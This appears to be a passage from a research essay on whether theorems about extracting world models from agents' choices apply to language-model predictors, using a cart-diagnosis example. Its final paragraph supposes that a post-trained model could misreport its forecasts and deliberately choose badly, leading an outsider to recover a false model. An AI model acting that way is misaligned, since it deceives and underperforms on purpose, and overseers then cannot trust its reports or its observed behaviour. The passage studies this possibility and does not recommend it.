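The theorems can apply to a pure predictor, and the best argument for this is a case where every assumption holds. Suppose an engineer trains a predictor on complete logs of expert controllers pursuing the diagnostic goals, connects it to the cart and always takes the most probable press. It then acts as the experts did and has no regret on these goals, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies and an outsider can recover the transition function from the predictor's choices. This is true even if the network is only imitating an agent, because no assumption of the theorem excludes imitation.

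The best argument against relying on this is that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption about regret, and low log loss doesn't show that the assumption holds for ordinary text. Someone has to establish competence separately for each prompt, sampling rule and set of goals. In the example of the expert and the novice, changing a name in the prompt can move the same network from perfect competence to complete failure. No evidence described here establishes a regret bound over the diagnostic goals for any language model trained on ordinary text.

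Even where competence is certain, the arrangement's world model may not be in the network. Suppose the prompt includes a manual that says R moves the cart 70% of the time. A network that can calculate binomial probabilities could then make every first press correctly without having learned anything about this cart in training. The theorem still holds, because the prompt is part of the policy, and the outsider still recovers 0.65. To find out where the information came from, the outsider can change the manual to say 90%. If the estimate rises to 0.85, the network was relying on the manual.

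Extracting a world model from an agent's choices is most useful when an outsider can't read the predictor's forecast of the next position directly. This can happen because the training data recorded only what experts chose, or because a post-trained model's stated forecasts are unreliable. In the second case, the choices may be unreliable too, since a character that misreports its forecasts could also choose badly on purpose. If it did, the outsider would recover a false model and would need to check the agent's actual success to find out.
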